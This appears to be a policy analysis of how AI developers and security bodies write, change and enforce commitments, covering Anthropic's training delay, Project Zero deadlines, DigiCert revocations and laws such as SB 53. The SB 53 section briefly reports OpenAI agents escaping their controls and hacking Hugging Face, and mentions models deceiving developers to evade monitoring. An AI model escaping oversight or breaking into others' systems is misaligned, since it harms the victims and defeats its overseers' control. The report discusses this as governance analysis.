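The training delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (how well its behavior matches what its developers intend) and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Amodei considered six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

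The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's forecasting model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can continue their other work during the six weeks, so a model that starts training in January may use better methods than one that started in November.

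Lifland considers the 14-day wait more important. He predicts that if Anthropic kept it up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed legislation would begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone, more than four times as long as the one Anthropic has tried. Lifland predicts that this longer wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

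Six weeks of work on security may be valuable even if the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only the estimated two to three days. But if research continues during the delay, Anthropic also loses less ground to its competitors. The delay is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices than its length suggests, and it probably falls short of the long and costly pause that Mowshowitz had described. The halt to new releases could cost Anthropic more, since customers pay for better models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which is expensive too.

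### What outsiders could predict or enforce

Of the main decisions, only the safeguards for Astra followed from a threshold that people outside the company could read beforehand.

| Decision | Published threshold behind it | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Mythos Preview from general release | None, according to Anthropic | A leaked draft, then the announcement |
| Strengthen safeguards for Astra | Critical level for cybersecurity | OpenAI's framework, then its assessment |
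| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | None cited | A newspaper report, then OpenAI's confirmation |
| Delay training of the next Claude model | None cited | Amodei's essay, at the end of the month when training was due to start |

A company that had planned a product around OpenAI's October release could not have predicted the cancellation. Most of these limits are also unenforceable. If Anthropic resumed general releases next week after a minor improvement to its filters, critics might think it had acted too soon, but they could not point to a standard it had failed to meet.

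By contrast, critics in the Mythos Preview case could argue that Anthropic had breached a written duty. Its scaling policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic did so in the system card on April 7. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that this was too late because launch partners already had the model. Whether it was late depends partly on whether giving a few partners access counts as a release. The possible breach is minor compared with the decision to withhold the model.

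These cases also make discretion look better than it is, because they include only the times a company chose to act and told people. A developer that noticed a new danger in 2026 and released its model anyway may have broken no rule and had no reason to announce its choice. Anthropic's Risk Reports reduce this problem somewhat, but they don't cover dangers that the company overlooked or decided to leave out.

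Some critics object to leaving such decisions to company leaders. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with giving governments the power to block releases, but supports it because he considers it better than trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. Amodei also wants legislation and hopes to formalize Anthropic's voluntary steps over time.

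Amodei's second essay also includes a conditional promise. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This resembles the old pause pledge, except that the condition is now the company's own belief. Nobody outside Anthropic could establish that the condition had been met, and a company with a lot to lose might be slow to conclude that AI can't be built safely.

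### What the earlier commitments had built

Anthropic could release Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview partly because it already had many of the tools it needed. Its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, teams that search for jailbreaks and rewards for outsiders who find them. Fable 5's cyber safeguards also used classifiers and access controls, along with monitoring and a program for researchers to report jailbreaks.

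Anthropic had activated the original protections in May 2025, 20 months after adopting the scaling policy. The comparison with nine weeks is rough, because the company did not need ASL-3 for part of those 20 months and may have begun work on the cyber safeguards before April 2026. But Karnofsky's account of coordinating engineers, support staff and cloud companies suggests that starting from nothing would have taken much longer. The commitment on biological weapons thus helped Anthropic respond to cyber threats, on which it had made no commitment.

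Anthropic removed cyber operations from its policy in February, but it still tested Mythos Preview's hacking skills and reported the results in April. In its current policy, Anthropic counts as a past success the pressure its earlier commitments put on staff to finish safety work. This is Anthropic's own assessment, but the reuse of its safeguards supports it.

The connection is weaker for the later decisions. A company does not need a classifier to delay a training run, and it is not clear that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its framework. Both companies also faced public pressure that autumn and might have made similar decisions without any earlier commitments. The best evidence that commitments help with unforeseen threats therefore comes from Fable 5. A developer without Anthropic's existing safeguards could still have withheld Mythos Preview, but would probably have had to keep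 the next model from the public for longer or release it with much weaker protection.

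## Fixed deadlines in computer security: disclosing flaws and revoking certificates

AI developers have only a few years' experience of keeping and revising commitments like these. Two rules in computer security are older and have been used far more. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, publishes the details of each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it to the software's maker. Certificate authorities, the firms that vouch for websites' identities, must cancel a wrongly issued certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the error. Both rules ran into events the people who wrote them had not foreseen.

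### Why Project Zero sets a deadline

For over a decade before Project Zero began in 2014, Google's researchers let software vendors decide when to publish a flaw. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came (Project Zero, 2019, updated July 2025). Attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers, so vendors can't safely take their time. Project Zero therefore gave them 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details.

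Project Zero's threat to publish a flaw on day 90 gives vendors a reason to hurry, and they would have less reason if they expected the team to wait. The team will sometimes be tempted to wait, because if there is still no fix on day 90, allowing another month may look safer for users. Willis (2020), writing for the team, said it wanted to apply its deadlines "without fear or favour", including to Google's own products.

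If attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days, because users are already in danger.

In February 2015, after publishing flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed by the deadline, the team added a 14-day grace period (MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015)). Vendors had complained of awkward timing, such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline. To use the grace period, a vendor had to tell the team before day 90 that it had scheduled a fix for a specific day within the extra two weeks. This escape clause is narrow and does not require anyone to judge the vendor's excuse.

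By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had applied the 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a fix, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5 percent of cases. For the 1,927 flaws since the grace period began, the figure is 96.9 percent, but this counts fixes that arrived during the grace period:

| Outcome since February 2015 | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor fixed the flaw within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
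| Vendor fixed it in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
| Project Zero published it without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |

Subtracting these from the totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which vendors fixed 83 percent within 90 days. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days has therefore hardly changed since 2015, though some vendors that used the grace period might have worked faster without it. The larger improvement probably came when the deadline was introduced. Project Zero reports that one vendor's response time fell by 40 percent over seven years and that another began releasing security updates twice as often.

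The team had also extended deadlines outside the written rules in ten cases arising from five episodes. The longest delay was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two design flaws in computer processors. Four of the ten cases involved the seven-day emergency deadline, which suggests that it was the hardest to keep.

### Five versions of the rule

| From | When Project Zero publishes a flaw that the vendor fixes in time |
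|---|---|
| 2014 | When the fix comes out or on day 90, at the researcher's discretion |
| January 2020 | Day 90, however early the fix |
| April 2021 | 30 days after the fix |
| July 2025 | As before, but it announces within a week that it has reported a flaw |
| November 2026 | Day 90, falling to day 60 in February 2027 and day 30 in January 2028 |

The 2020 version addressed three problems. Some vendors rushed out fixes that attackers could easily get around, users needed time to install updates, and researchers on the team sometimes disagreed about when a flaw counted as fixed. Under the new rule, a vendor that released a fix on day 20 gave its users 70 days to update before attackers could read the details. Willis announced it as a 12-month trial.

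When the trial ended, Willis (2021) acknowledged that vendors had not worked noticeably faster. Vendors also still worried that the team published details before most users had updated. The 2021 version therefore set aside 30 days for users to update, so if a vendor fixed a flaw on day 47, Project Zero published the details on day 77. The team also added a three-day grace period to the seven-day deadline. Willis called the change "a slight regression" for rapid publication and said the team would likely shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022. It did not, and the 90-day and 30-day periods lasted until November 2026. The team broke no promise, since Willis had only called the reduction likely, but the forecast was of little use to vendors.

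The 2025 change addressed a delay that the deadline did not cover, in which a chip maker might fix a flaw promptly but the phone makers that use its chips took months to pass the fix on. Willis (2025) announced that the team would publish the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, without technical details, so that phone makers would know to ask about a fix. He conceded that this might bring unwelcome attention to vendors that do not supply other companies. The security expert Bruce Schneier had "mixed feelings" about the change (Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025)).

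The announcements also let outsiders check whether the team treats Google like everyone else. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed six flaws from that year that had passed their deadlines without a fix. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

### What AI changed

Ten days later, Project Zero replaced the rule because of AI. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* that language models help attackers find flaws sooner and work out almost immediately what a fix repairs. Waiting 30 days after a fix therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. It dropped the grace period and will publish on the deadline whether or not it agrees that the vendor has fixed the flaw.

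The team phased in the shorter deadlines after consulting the vendors that receive most of its reports. They warned that an abrupt change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers and might lead companies to neglect more serious flaws that had no deadline. Some vendors might also decide they could not meet the deadline and stop trying. Anthropic had a similar problem with its requirement for security against state-backed hackers.

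Even the phased deadlines are demanding. By November 3, vendors had fixed 57 of the flaws on the 2026 list, 36 of them within 60 days and only 19 within 30. Vendors were working to a 90-day deadline, so they may speed up under shorter ones. But the figures leave out flaws that were still open, which will tend to take longer to fix.

If vendors do not speed up, Project Zero will publish many more flaws that have no fix. It used to argue that publishing unfixed flaws did little harm, partly because turning one of its reports into a working attack took a lot of skill and effort. AI weakens that argument as well as the argument for waiting. Silvanovich accepts that delay still has short-term benefits, which is one reason the deadline will not fall to 30 days until 2028.

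The new policy lists three exceptions: flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws that someone else has made public, and cases where the vendor asks for publication. Silvanovich says the team will still occasionally make other exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown. She gives no criteria for these, so vendors can only go by how rarely the team has made them in the past.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

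The deadline for revoking certificates is much shorter. When someone visits the hospital's patient portal, the browser checks a certificate that links the site to the hospital's domain name. A certificate authority issues the certificate after verifying that the applicant controls the domain. Browser makers decide which authorities to trust and require them to follow the Baseline Requirements. Authorities and browser makers write these rules together in an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum. If an authority learns that it should not have relied on its check of a domain, it must revoke the certificate within 24 hours. For some other errors, it has five days.

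In July 2024, DigiCert, a large certificate authority, discovered such an error. Customers can prove they control a domain by adding a random code from DigiCert to the domain's public records. In one version of this method, the code becomes part of a new web address and must begin with an underscore. Starting in 2019, part of DigiCert's system neither added the underscore nor checked for it. The company fixed this by accident in June 2024 while simplifying its software, but learned of the error only after an outsider had asked about its codes more than once.

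DigiCert (2024) told customers that the missing underscore created a practically negligible risk, but that "No extensions or delays are permitted". A critic on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where certificate authorities report such incidents, replied that the risk was real. Some services let anyone create addresses under the service's own domain but reserve those that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, a user might have been able to create the address that DigiCert asked for and obtain a certificate for a domain that belonged to someone else. This explanation is convincing, and it supports a rule that does not let the company responsible for an error decide how serious it is.

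The error affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers. Rowley wrote in the first incident report, *DigiCert*, that the company did not expect a delay. DigiCert emailed customers on the evening of July 29 and counted the 24-hour deadline from then, although it had reported the error publicly about 20 hours earlier.

One customer, Alegeus Technologies, runs portals for employee benefits, including health benefits. It sued DigiCert in Utah for breach of contract and asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that can keep things as they are until a court has time to consider the case. The court granted it about 20 hours after DigiCert's email, postponing revocation of Alegeus's certificates for up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*. DigiCert confirmed that its agreement with Alegeus gave it the right to revoke. The court could still grant the order because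 courts also consider whether waiting would cause irreparable harm and whether an order serves the public interest, as slides from the CA/Browser Forum (2025) explain.

The order protected only Alegeus, but DigiCert had also heard from telecommunications, cloud and healthcare companies that could not replace their certificates in time. Within an hour of the order, it extended the final deadline for everyone to 120 hours, though it meant to give the extra time only to customers with exceptional circumstances and to revoke the rest sooner. Because it had been refusing every request for a delay, it had no records or procedure for deciding who qualified. On August 1, its staff gave up sorting the many new requests and let everyone who had not already finished wait until August 3. In *DigiCert*, a second report about the delay, Rowley (2024) records that the company revoked all the website certificates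 by the new deadline.

Google's Chrome team had told DigiCert that it could not grant exceptions to jointly written rules, so DigiCert had to weigh the risks itself. The team required a public report on the delay but said that this incident alone would not lead to punishment. DigiCert still had reason to avoid a record of repeated delays. About a month earlier, Chrome had announced that it would stop trusting another authority, Entrust, because it had repeatedly failed to follow the rules. Many of those failures were late revocations, according to *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024).

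### Making an emergency routine

DigiCert said the delay happened mainly because most affected customers replaced their certificates by hand. Some customers had mistaken its emails for a scam, and even some with automated systems could not finish within 24 hours. The company's only formal remedy was to adopt ARI, a system that lets it signal customers' software to renew a certificate early. DigiCert first gave the due date for this as January 2038, then changed it to December 2024 after commenters on the tracker noticed.

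Critics proposed stronger measures. One wanted DigiCert to revoke certificates before telling customers, and another suggested refusing to serve any customer that went to court. In a discussion started by Ladd (2024), *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system*, a participant called for customer agreements that would make courts reject requests to delay revocation. DigiCert doubted that it could restrict anyone's right to use the courts, and would not promise never to delay revocation again.

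The industry kept the 24-hour limit and tried to make it easier to meet. In 2025, Mozilla began requiring authorities to plan for revoking large numbers of certificates and to test those plans every year. The CA/Browser Forum also voted to shorten the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. A hospital that must replace its certificate every few weeks will almost certainly use software to do it, and can then use the same software in an emergency. The rules exempt the shortest-lived certificates from revocation because they soon expire. DigiCert removed the cause of its own error by withdrawing that version of the underscore method in October 2025 (DigiCert's *Use the DNS CNAME DCV method*).

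### Changing a rule without losing trust

Project Zero has repeatedly revised its rule, but vendors still have good reason to believe its deadlines. It published its reasons with each version, and in 2020 and 2021 it set the old and new rules side by side. It also admitted when a trial had failed. Vendors have 81 days' notice of the 60-day deadline and more than a year's notice of the 30-day one. By contrast, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard.

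Exceptions worked best when they required little judgment. Project Zero required vendors to give a date to use its grace period, and they used it successfully 238 times. DigiCert had to decide which of thousands of customers had exceptional circumstances, and it gave up within two days. Even the grace period became too much work once AI multiplied the number of flaws. An AI developer that plans to consider exceptions one at a time should expect the same difficulty, since a new kind of attack could lead many customers to request exceptions at the same time.

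Practice helped too. Project Zero could learn from the outcomes of thousands of reports when it revised its deadlines, and certificate authorities now have to rehearse revoking certificates. Anthropic never used its pause pledge before removing it, so it had no comparable record of how the pledge worked.

The comparison with AI developers is weaker in other ways. Project Zero's deadline mostly burdens other companies, whereas a developer that promises to delete data or delay a model bears much of the burden itself. The revocation rule binds the firms that helped write it, but it binds all of them, so a certificate authority that follows it doesn't have to worry that its rivals are allowed to be more lenient. When Anthropic promised to pause, it had no assurance that its rivals would be bound to do the same.

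Breaches of these deadlines are also much easier to see. Anyone can compare the date of a Project Zero report with the date of publication. After DigiCert listed its affected certificates, a volunteer looked up every serial number in public records within about an hour and posted the results. Outsiders can't check in this way whether an AI developer has deleted the hospital's requests.

Finally, browser makers can punish a certificate authority by making its new certificates useless on most people's computers. The hospital can stop using Claude if Anthropic breaks a promise, but it can't make everyone else's software reject Claude.

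## Laws that hold developers to what they publish

A government, unlike a customer, can fine a developer that breaks its word. California, New York and the European Union now have rules requiring the largest AI developers to write and follow a plan for managing severe risks. Older laws against deceiving consumers cover a much wider range of public promises. Developers can still change their commitments under both, but the law limits how quietly they can do so and when a change can apply to data that customers have already handed over.

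### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework.

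The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and protection of model weights. The law sets no thresholds or safeguards of its own. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

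The words "comply with" turn a voluntary statement into a duty. If a company writes that it will test every model for a certain ability and then skips the test, only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. Because outsiders rarely see whether a company ran a test, the law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the authorities.

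A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law does not define "material", and nobody has to approve the change or its justification. The 30 days also seem to start when the company makes the change, so it could loosen a safeguard on June 1 and not tell the public until July 1. Project Zero, by contrast, announced its shorter deadlines well in advance.

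SB 53 would probably not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard in May 2025, because Anthropic published the new wording and its reasons. The law would have mattered if Anthropic had left the old wording on its website while working to the lower standard. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but it can rewrite the framework at almost no cost. Even the maximum fine is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. An earlier draft, described in a California Assembly analysis, would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

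A developer can use SB 53 to bind itself more tightly. Its framework must describe how it will make revisions, and the developer must follow that process. If it committed in its framework to 60 days' notice before loosening any safeguard, loosening one without that notice would break the law.

The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. In a situation that recalls the Pentagon dispute, an agency could in principle negotiate terms that override part of a developer's framework.

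### An incident below the threshold

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controls and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

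A developer must report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and must report harm from a catastrophic risk once that harm has occurred. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone can fall outside all of these definitions.

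Most of the definitions of an incident in California's SB 53 depend on the harm rather than on a particular technique, which avoids a common mistake. But they set the level of harm so high that the state can miss the early warnings it would most like to have. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to change the definitions of the models and companies covered, but the required review does not include the definition of an incident.

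### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, so a developer now faces up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

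The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), copies California's rules on following, reviewing and changing a framework almost word for word. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a California framework must describe only how the developer "approaches" it. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York may be able to respond to a new danger without passing another law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

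The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. They can show that they do so by following the voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. A signatory must adopt a safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the European Commission that a model meets the legal threshold. It must also keep the framework at the state of the art, a minimum standard that California's law does not set.

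Signatories to the Code reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to believe that a framework is no longer adequate. A new kind of attack could therefore trigger a review at once. Signatories must log what changed in each revision and why, and send the full text to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. They have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

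| | California | New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Full framework, with justified redactions | Full framework, with justified redactions | Summary, where necessary |
| Regular review | Every year | Every year | Every 12 months, or sooner if inadequate |
| After a change | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Publish it with a justification within 30 days | Send it to the AI Office with reasons within five business days |
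| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start of penalties | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

The European fines are for violating the AI Act, so a company that departs from the Code may still avoid a fine if it can show that it met the Act's requirements in another way. But for a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $300 million, 300 times as much as California could collect for one violation.

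### Breaking a promise to consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a special AI law. A company that publishes a promise about customers' data and breaks it may have deceived them, even if nobody required the promise.

The FTC's first case about a material change to a privacy policy involved Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway's website promised that it would not sell, rent or loan customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In April 2003, the company began renting out customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's age ranges and genders. On June 20, it posted a new policy that allowed it to share customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. It kept renting out information from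 people who had bought its products under the old policy.

The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004) treated this as three separate wrongs. Renting the data was deceptive because Gateway had promised not to, and replacing the policy without notice was deceptive because Gateway had promised to notify customers of material changes. Applying the new policy to data collected under the old one was unfair, which in this area of law means it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit. Customers could not avoid the harm because they had already handed over their details.

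The FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) required Gateway to give up the $4,608 it had earned and to get customers' "express affirmative" consent before applying any later material change to information it already held. The order bound only Gateway, which settled without admitting that it had broken the law. Gateway's policy had promised customers a chance to opt out after any change, but the company never notified them. The case therefore did not establish whether notice and an opt-out would have been enough.

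In February 2024, the FTC applied the same reasoning to AI in a blog post, *Quietly Changing Your Terms of Service Could Be Unfair or Deceptive* (2024). The agency warned companies against adopting looser data practices and telling customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive*, 2024). It also recognized that companies may be tempted to resolve a conflict between their promises and their need for data by rewriting the promises (VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training*). The post warns companies how the agency interprets the law but does not create new rules.

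### One retention change, applied forwards and backwards

Suppose a developer promises users of its chat app that it will delete every chat after 30 days. On August 1, it discovers a slow attack and prominently announces that it will now keep chats for 180 days. It then has to decide which chats the new period covers. One user sent a chat on July 20, and another sent one on August 10.

| | Deletion of the July 20 chat | Deletion of the August 10 chat |
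|---|---|---|
| Old policy | August 19 | September 9 |
| New policy for future chats only | August 19 | February 6 |
| New policy for all stored chats | January 16 | February 6 |

The August user could read the announcement and decide not to send the chat, but the July user had no such choice. If the developer kept the July user's chat until January without asking, that user would have a complaint much like that of Gateway's customers.

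If the developer limits the change to future chats, it loses the use of at most the 30 days of chats it holds on August 1, though those may be the most useful ones. Asking users to opt in could help with stolen accounts, whose real owners have good reason to agree, but not with the attackers' own accounts, since attackers will refuse or ignore the request.

The developer might also argue that keeping the July chats is fair because it protects people from the attack. This is a better argument than Gateway had, since Gateway was only earning money from marketers, but it is a defense only against the charge of unfairness. In its complaint, the FTC called the broken promise deceptive without weighing benefits. A developer that may need old data in an emergency should therefore include that exception in its original promise, as OpenAI had done for legal duties before the 2025 preservation order.

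Anthropic's 30-day retention rule resembles the forward-looking version because it applied only to new requests. Large customers would also turn to their contracts before consumer law, which matters most to people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and cannot negotiate the terms.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

On October 14, 2026, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible harm to consumers (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, Axios). Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents and safeguards. The agency also wanted marketing materials and documents about privacy policies, according to Axios's source, cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On October 26, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi (2026), in *The FTC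 is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

The FTC made these demands to gather evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it may compare what the companies told customers about safety with what they did. If so, the inquiry could cover promises that SB 53 does not, because a statement can mislead customers without concerning a catastrophe. The inquiry could also make companies warier of describing their safeguards at all.

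### Why enforceable promises become vaguer

Under SB 53, a developer that misses a published testing deadline by a few days, as Anthropic once did, could be in violation. The fine would probably be small because it depends on severity, but a cautious lawyer would still advise the company to promise "regular" tests instead of setting a deadline. That promise is almost impossible to violate, and it tells the public very little about when the tests will happen.

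The law adds to this incentive by treating statements and actions differently. A company that makes a false statement about its compliance has a defense if it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. The law provides no such defense for a company that tries in good faith to follow its framework and fails. The framework with the least legal risk therefore describes general processes and includes few dates or numbers. A developer that publishes strict internal standards takes on legal risk that a developer without such standards does not face.

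California chose to accept some of this risk. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that legislators risked locking in bad policies if they wrote rules too early and leaving people unprotected if they waited. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and uses their disclosures to gather evidence for later laws. That approach works only if the disclosures are informative, and California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

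### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major developer to announce how it would comply with SB 53, on December 19, 2025 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025)). It wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other legal requirements, rather than using its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic describes the RSP as its voluntary policy, which reflects what it thinks best practice should be even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

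The legal document goes further than the voluntary one in some areas. It has tiers for assessing cyber offense, for which the RSP has no threshold, and it covers radiological and nuclear threats, which RSP version 3.0 dropped. It also now covers harmful manipulation, which was not on the list of risks when Anthropic first announced the framework. Manipulation is one of the main risks in the EU Code, so Anthropic may have added it to satisfy European rules.

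There are good reasons to keep the documents separate. Anthropic revised the RSP five times between February and July 2026, and regulators would struggle to enforce a legal document that changed so often. The RSP also discusses goals that Anthropic may not reach. If missing one could lead to a lawsuit, the company's lawyers would probably remove the goal or make it easier, and the public would lose a useful account of what the company thinks is necessary. Anthropic also voluntarily makes more public than the law requires. Williams and Freund find that its Risk Reports contain broadly the same kind of information as the regular summaries required by SB 53, which go to the state in confidence.

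Critics can point to Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which said companies would have to be "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks" or pay penalties. Anthropic said the law would formalize what leading developers already did, and gave its own RSP as an example. But it then put its legal commitments in a separate document. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic removed the pause pledge, but the pledge was in the RSP, which Anthropic treats as voluntary. If every developer divides its promises this way, the state will enforce only the promises that were easy to keep.

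The separation may be less complete than Anthropic intends. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", a definition that fits much of the RSP. The law does not address a company that has two such documents, so the attorney general could argue that both count. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. Anthropic could therefore be liable for lying in the RSP about its safeguards, even if it would not be liable for missing one of the RSP's goals.

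On balance, having two documents is reasonable as long as the legal one contains specific duties. For example, Anthropic would risk little by repeating in the legal document the RSP's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections against biological and chemical weapons.

Legislators could also require minimum standards for frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May, would require the state to adopt such standards by July 2028 and review them every year in light of new research and incidents. Developers could then no longer satisfy the law with vague wording alone, but officials would have to decide which safeguards are necessary, and a new threat could make their standards outdated between reviews. California took a smaller step in September 2026 by enacting two laws that set up a system of independent organizations to verify AI systems (WilmerHale's *California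 Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)). These organizations could eventually check whether a developer follows its framework, though they would have little to check if the framework promised only "regular" tests.

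## Ways to write commitments that stay credible and can change

A court or regulator can hold a developer only to the words it chose, so much depends on the drafting. In seven earlier cases, a new fact put pressure on a commitment, and the terms of the change were very different:

| Case | Promise, and to whom | What held it in place | New fact | Who decided | Notice | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
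| OpenAI's deletion terms, 2025 | Delete chats and logs within 30 days; users and API customers | Contracts and public statements | News publishers wanted the chats as evidence | A court | None | Users whose chats stayed in storage; OpenAI |
| Anthropic's retention rule, 2026 | Store no requests; customers with zero data retention (ZDR) | Contracts | Some attacks show up only across many requests | Anthropic | Same day, but only for new models | Customers that wanted the new models; Anthropic, in lost business |
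| Anthropic's rules on hacking, 2025 | Which uses are allowed; all customers | Terms that Anthropic writes | Models could act on computers by themselves | Anthropic | One month | Customers with newly forbidden uses |
| Anthropic's limits on military use, 2026 | No autonomous warfare or mass surveillance; the public | Contract terms and Anthropic's refusal to drop them | The Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" | Anthropic kept the promise; the government excluded it | Three days to accept | Anthropic and contractors that used Claude |
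| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2026 | Stop if safeguards were late; the public and staff | Reputation | The next safeguards looked unattainable | Anthropic's board | None in public | People who had relied on the pledge; Anthropic's reputation |
| Project Zero's deadlines, 2026 | Publish flaws on fixed dates; software vendors and users | A public record of every deadline | AI sped up the search for flaws | Project Zero | 81 days before the first shorter deadline | Vendors, and users of unfixed software |
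| DigiCert's revocations, 2024 | Revoke faulty certificates within 24 hours; browser makers | Browser makers' power to withdraw trust | Many customers could not replace certificates in time | A court for one customer, DigiCert for the rest | None | Visitors to the affected sites, through added risk |

In every case, people who had no vote on the outcome bore some of the burden. Only Project Zero gave more than a month's notice, even though it also faced a fast-moving threat. A careful drafter can improve on these terms in several ways, but each has a weakness.

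### Fix the purpose and a minimum, and leave the means open

A developer can make a commitment's purpose hard to change but its methods easy to update. *Article XIV* of a draft treaty on AI works this way. A majority of the treaty's executive council could approve new definitions and methods, but changing the purpose of an article would require a formal amendment.

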